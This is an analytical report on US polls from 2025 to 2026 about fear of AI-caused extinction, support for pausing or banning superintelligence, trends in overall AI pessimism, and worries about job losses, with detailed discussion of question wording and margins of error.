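The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI varies even more with the question. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In October, YouGov (2025) asked in a poll for Yahoo how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. The following year, The Argument, an American magazine, asked voters a similar question and published the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

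| Field dates | Sample | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult US citizens | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" |
| 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 53% likely, 47% unlikely |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

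The 53% is the most quotable of these figures and probably the least reliable. It comes from a forced-choice question, with no middle or "not sure" answer. On the previous question, about AI's overall effect on humanity, 13% said they weren't sure. Anyone equally unsure about extinction had to pick a side or skip the question. Only 20% called the destruction of humanity "very likely", while another 34% called it "somewhat likely" (the total is 53% rather than 54% because of rounding).

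The other answers in that poll suggest that "likely" didn't mean much. The question about destroying humanity was the last of five predictions, and between 53% and 64% of people called each of them likely. One prediction was that AI would never surpass human intelligence (61%), and another was that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it (63%). At least 24% of adults must have called both likely. Only 47% had just told YouGov that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least about 6% of adults said AI was likely to destroy humanity without saying its effect would be mostly negative.

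The August question measured something different, because respondents had only three picks from a list of possible causes of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), while 11% chose the bees dying out. Someone who thinks AI could well end humanity might leave it out because three other causes seem likelier, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still choose AI. Democrats picked AI less often than Republicans (12% against 18%), but this may have little to do with their views on AI, because 56% of Democrats used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

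Questions about concern give higher figures than questions about likelihood, since a person can reasonably be concerned about a danger that will probably never happen. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. In the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 58% saw a risk to humankind's future, and YouGov has found rising concern when it repeats a question about AI ending the human race. People may express concern even if the question doesn't mention AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% were very or somewhat concerned.

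None of these percentages is a good estimate of how many Americans seriously expect AI to kill everyone. The Argument's 27% may be closer than the 53%, but voters' priorities suggest that most of those 27% don't treat extinction as an urgent political problem. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and included AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to prioritize AI (about 7% did) than other voters (5% to 6%).

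The magazine's headline, that a quarter of voters "don't care", overstates the result, because respondents had only two choices and someone worried about both prices and health care could not also pick AI. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. Jain compared this with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade gave little indication of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. If Jain is right, AI's low ranking could change within months, with little warning from polls.

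### Slowing down, pausing and banning in 2026

Polls with no campaign group behind them have since supported the general finding that Americans want more caution. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar figure, 64%, from an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, who were drawn from a probability panel and interviewed between 24 and 28 September. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". Eight in ten adults also wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

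CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found mainly that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. However, in a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters that month by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported and 25% opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, the bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

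The two results are compatible if people see the pause as temporary and think of superintelligence as separate from the AI they use. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, and few people would want to defend that. The poll also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% can't be split between the two. The Future of Life Institute's results suggest that support for a permanent ban alone would be lower, because only 30% of adults had said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

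Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The difference between this 58% and the 64% of a year earlier doesn't show that opposition fell, because the 2025 figure came from all adults, and more than half of it was people who would accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe. Some of those people might not say they oppose companies building it.

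## Through 2025 and into 2026: whether worry rose, and what people feared for jobs

Most of the superintelligence polls asked their questions only once, so they can't show whether Americans were becoming more worried. Three trackers, which repeat the same question over months or years, measured Americans' overall view of AI in 2025, but their trends differ. YouGov (2025) found pessimism rising steeply in the first half of the year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that concern hardly moved in Pew's series. Bentley-Gallup's *Business in Society Survey* (2025) found less pessimism than two years earlier, but Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that most of that decline had reversed within a year.

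The table also includes later YouGov results from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and a survey conducted from 31 March to 2 April 2026.

| Date | YouGov: AI will affect society negatively | Pew: more concerned than excited | Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 52% | 40% |
| Spring 2024 | – | – | 31% |
| August 2024 | – | 51% | – |
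| December 2024 | 34% | – | – |
| March 2025 | 40% | – | – |
| April 2025 | 41% | – | – |
| May 2025 | – | – | 31% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% | – |
| August 2025 | 45% | – | – |
| January 2026 | 49% | – | – |
| April 2026 | 46% | – | – |
| May 2026 | – | – | 39% |
| June 2026 | – | 52% | – |

In December 2024, about as many people told YouGov that AI would have a positive effect on society (35%) as a negative one (34%). By June 2025, the negative share had risen to 47% and the positive share had fallen to 26%. The negative share then stayed between 45% and 49% until April 2026, and the differences within that range could be due to chance.

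YouGov's polls give little support to Gallup's suggestion that people may accept AI more as they use it more. In March, according to YouGov (2025), 28% of adults used AI at least weekly, and 17% of those users expected it to have a negative effect on society. In June, 32% did, and 27% of them expected a negative effect. But each poll included only about 300 to 360 weekly users, and the newer users may have been more sceptical from the start, so established users didn't necessarily change their minds.

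### Was the rise larger than chance?

YouGov also reported that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 5.7 points (√(4² + 4²)). The 6-point rise only just exceeds that, so the true change could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 12 points.

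Even that slightly overstates the evidence. YouGov rounds its percentages, so the unrounded rise could have been as small as 5 points. YouGov also repeated many questions in June, and at the usual 95% confidence level, about one comparison in twenty will exceed its margin of error by chance even if no opinions have changed. An article about the survey will naturally mention the largest changes.

In April 2026, YouGov found 45% concerned about extinction, up 8 points from March 2025. The margin of error for that difference is about 5.5 points, so concern probably did rise among the kind of people YouGov surveys. The March and June 2025 polls alone would be weak evidence of a rise.

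### Why the trackers differ

Wording is one possible reason. YouGov ran two surveys within a week of each other in August 2025, both using its opt-in panel. In the first, 45% said the effects of AI on society would be negative, and 6% were "not sure". In the second, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 36% said the drawbacks of AI for society outweighed the benefits, and 19% chose "don't know". Opinion is very unlikely to have shifted nine points in a few days, so the wording of the questions and answer options must account for most of the gap.

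The answers a poll offers can also change the share of optimists more than the share of pessimists. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer about AI's effects, and 27% chose it. Only 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects, while 47% expected mostly or entirely negative ones. A few weeks later, the middle answer was "neither positive nor negative" and the other answers started at "somewhat". This time, 31% expected at least somewhat positive effects and 46% at least somewhat negative ones.

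These comparisons explain the differences in level. Wording may also explain the different trends, but that is conjecture. Pew asks only whether concern outweighs excitement, so someone who was already more concerned than excited, and then became alarmed, would give the same answer both times. Pew might therefore miss a rise that YouGov picks up. Many of the people most easily worried may also have become more concerned than excited before 2025, since the share who were rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

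The pollsters also use different types of panel, and only YouGov's is opt-in. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five 2026 surveys and leaves out all opt-in polls because they can be badly biased. But a constant bias would not create a false trend, because it would raise or lower every reading equally. Opt-in bias could explain YouGov's rise only if it grew during early 2025, and there is no direct evidence that it did. Panel type also can't explain why Bentley-Gallup found an 8-point rise between 2025 and 2026 while Pew found a 2-point rise, since neither uses an opt-in panel.

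Differences in timing don't resolve the conflict either. Pew ran surveys in August 2024 and June 2025, before and after almost all of the rise YouGov recorded, but found no increase. Pessimism may have dipped in late 2024 and then returned to its earlier level, which would mean YouGov started measuring at a low point. This is also conjecture, because neither Pew nor Bentley-Gallup has data from that winter.

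A telephone poll supports Bentley-Gallup's finding of a later rise. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

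The evidence is more consistent on whether negative or positive views are more common. All five surveys in Roser's comparison drew random samples, and all found more negative than positive views, although they used different questions. The margin was smallest in the October 2026 poll covered by ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57% in that poll called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Strong views were still mostly negative, with 17% answering "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

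### Young adults and older adults moved in opposite directions

Pew's total stayed almost level partly because changes in different age groups cancelled out. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park:

| Age | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 56% | 59% |
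| All adults | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in 2024, but in 2026 they were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64. Their 16-point rise is too large to be sampling error alone. Even if only 400 of them had answered each survey, the margin of error for the change would have been about 7 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The 9-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 is less certain, though the 2025 figure lies between those for 2024 and 2026, which is consistent with a steady decline.

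Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, so nearly all of the shift in this group's views was towards feeling equally concerned and excited. Among under-30s, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11%.

Gallup found a similar change among young adults. The share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share stayed at 31% from 2024 to 2025, even as it rose among the young.

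Two online polls give a different picture of young people. In YouGov's polling, the share of under-30s who expected AI to have a negative effect on society was 44% in August 2025, 56% in January 2026 and 44% again in April, with fewer than 300 under-30s in each poll. Napolitan News Service's *Voters Split on What AI Means for America* (2025) reported that voters aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic age group in December 2025, with 57% saying AI programs like ChatGPT were good for America. Mentioning ChatGPT may have made people think of a tool they liked, and registered voters under 35 aren't the same group as all adults under 30.

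Pew and Gallup are probably more reliable here, because opt-in polls can be especially inaccurate for young people. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

Political groups have diverged too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The change of president may have contributed, as it apparently did to views on whether the government could regulate AI, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of other causes.

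### Fear for the country and fear for oneself

Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In March 2025, YouGov found that 40% expected a negative effect on society and 28% expected one on their own lives. In April 2026, the share expecting a negative effect on society was 46%, and the share expecting one on their own lives was again 28%. Polls on jobs show a similar difference.

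The highest 2025 figures on jobs came from questions about the whole country. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a poll for Reuters of 4,446 adults from a probability panel, interviewed between 13 and 18 August 2025. In the poll, 71% (±1.5 points) were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. As with extinction, some respondents may worry about this without expecting it to happen.

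Quinnipiac University polled 1,562 adults by telephone from 3 to 7 April 2025. In the poll, 56% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 21% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, called this a "Workforce Paradox".

The two results are compatible. If everyone correctly expected AI to eliminate a tenth of all jobs, 100% would predict fewer jobs, and nine in ten workers would be right to feel secure. Some workers may well be too confident about their own jobs, but the gap between 56% and 21% is not evidence of that.

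"Obsolete" is also a strong word. In June 2025, YouGov found that 35% of workers were concerned about losing their jobs or having their hours reduced. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) reports a survey from around the new year in which 23% of adults were concerned about AI taking their job in 2026. Since 28% of the sample did not work, that is about 32% of those who did. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) reported that 44% of people in the workforce thought AI was likely to affect their job negatively over the next few years. Negative effects could include duller work or lower pay, so the higher figure is unsurprising.

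YouGov's figure for workers' own jobs had barely changed, at 35% in both July 2023 and March 2024 and 34% in August 2024. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. That fall is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even with only about 500 workers in a poll. Perhaps workers had seen AI arrive in their industry without many layoffs, or perhaps the surrounding questions had changed. Both are guesses, and the fall is hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that pessimism about society grew in the same period.

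### The 2026 repeats

Pollsters asked most of these questions again in 2026, and expectations for the country had worsened in every case.

| Pollster and question | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Gallup: fewer US jobs within 10 years | 73% (May 2025) | 79% (May) |
| McClain and Park (Pew): fewer US jobs within 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June) |
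| Quinnipiac University: workers concerned about their job becoming obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March) |
| YouGov: workers concerned about losing their job or hours | 35% (June 2025) | 36% (April) |
| YouGov: workers expecting fewer jobs in their industry | 31% (June 2025) | 41% (April) |

Expectations about jobs changed most among young adults in both Pew's and Gallup's polls. The share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% over two years in Pew's polls, and from 62% to 75% over one year in Gallup's. Gallup also found a 9-point rise, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59. The fall in general concern among Pew's respondents aged 50 to 64 doesn't seem to reflect new confidence about employment, since 72% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 69% in 2024.

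It is less clear whether workers became more afraid for their own jobs. Quinnipiac found a rise from 21% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, compared with 24% in 2023. YouGov found almost no change. The gap between the two polls narrowed from 14 points to 6, so some workers may have gone from fearing reduced hours to fearing that their jobs would disappear. Alternatively, Quinnipiac's 2025 result may have been unusually low.

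Few people had experienced such losses. In April 2026, YouGov asked whether respondents or anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because AI had taken over some or all of the work. Only 2% said it had happened to them, and 74% said it had happened to nobody they knew. Most of the fear was therefore about the future, which helps explain why it could grow quickly without a similar change in people's own work.

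### How much of the rise happened in 2025?

Quinnipiac's two readings are from April 2025 and March 2026, and Gallup's are from May of each year, so some of the increase they found may have happened in 2026. Pew's figures on jobs don't show whether it did, because they include no reading between August 2024 and June 2026. The series that RMG Research, a polling firm, runs for Napolitan News Service is a better guide to timing because it has two readings in the second half of 2025. RMG surveyed 1,000 registered voters online each time.

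Napolitan News Service reported that 68% of respondents were concerned about AI taking American workers' jobs in June 2023, 70% in July 2025 and 77% in December 2025. The 7-point rise between the two 2025 polls is larger than the 4.4-point margin of error for the difference, based on a margin of 3.1 points for each poll. Most of the rise was in the share who were "somewhat concerned", which went from 36% in July (Napolitan News Service, 2025) to 41% in December. The share who were "very concerned" rose from 34% to 36%.

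Other answers in the series suggest that July may be an unreliable starting point. The share of voters who called AI bad for America rose from 28% in July to 40% in December, while the share who called it good fell from 48% to 41%. But voters had also been almost evenly split in June 2023, at 35% good and 34% bad. Voters may really have been more optimistic in July, or RMG's sample may have been unusually optimistic by chance. If the sample was unusual, job concern probably rose by less than 7 points between July and December, though December's figure would still be 9 points above the 2023 figure.

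The share of voters who were unsure whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates also fell. The share who said no rose from 42% to 49%, and the share who said yes rose from 24% to 27%.

YouGov's results suggest that expectations about jobs had already worsened by early autumn. In February 2026, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, with no significant change since September 2025 (YouGov, 2026), and the April figure was 64%. This fits RMG's results if most of the increase came between late July and September, or if people's worry kept growing after their forecasts had settled. At least some of the rise in fear about jobs therefore probably happened in 2025, but RMG's 7 points are a better estimate of the 2025 rise than the 14 points Quinnipiac measured over a longer period.
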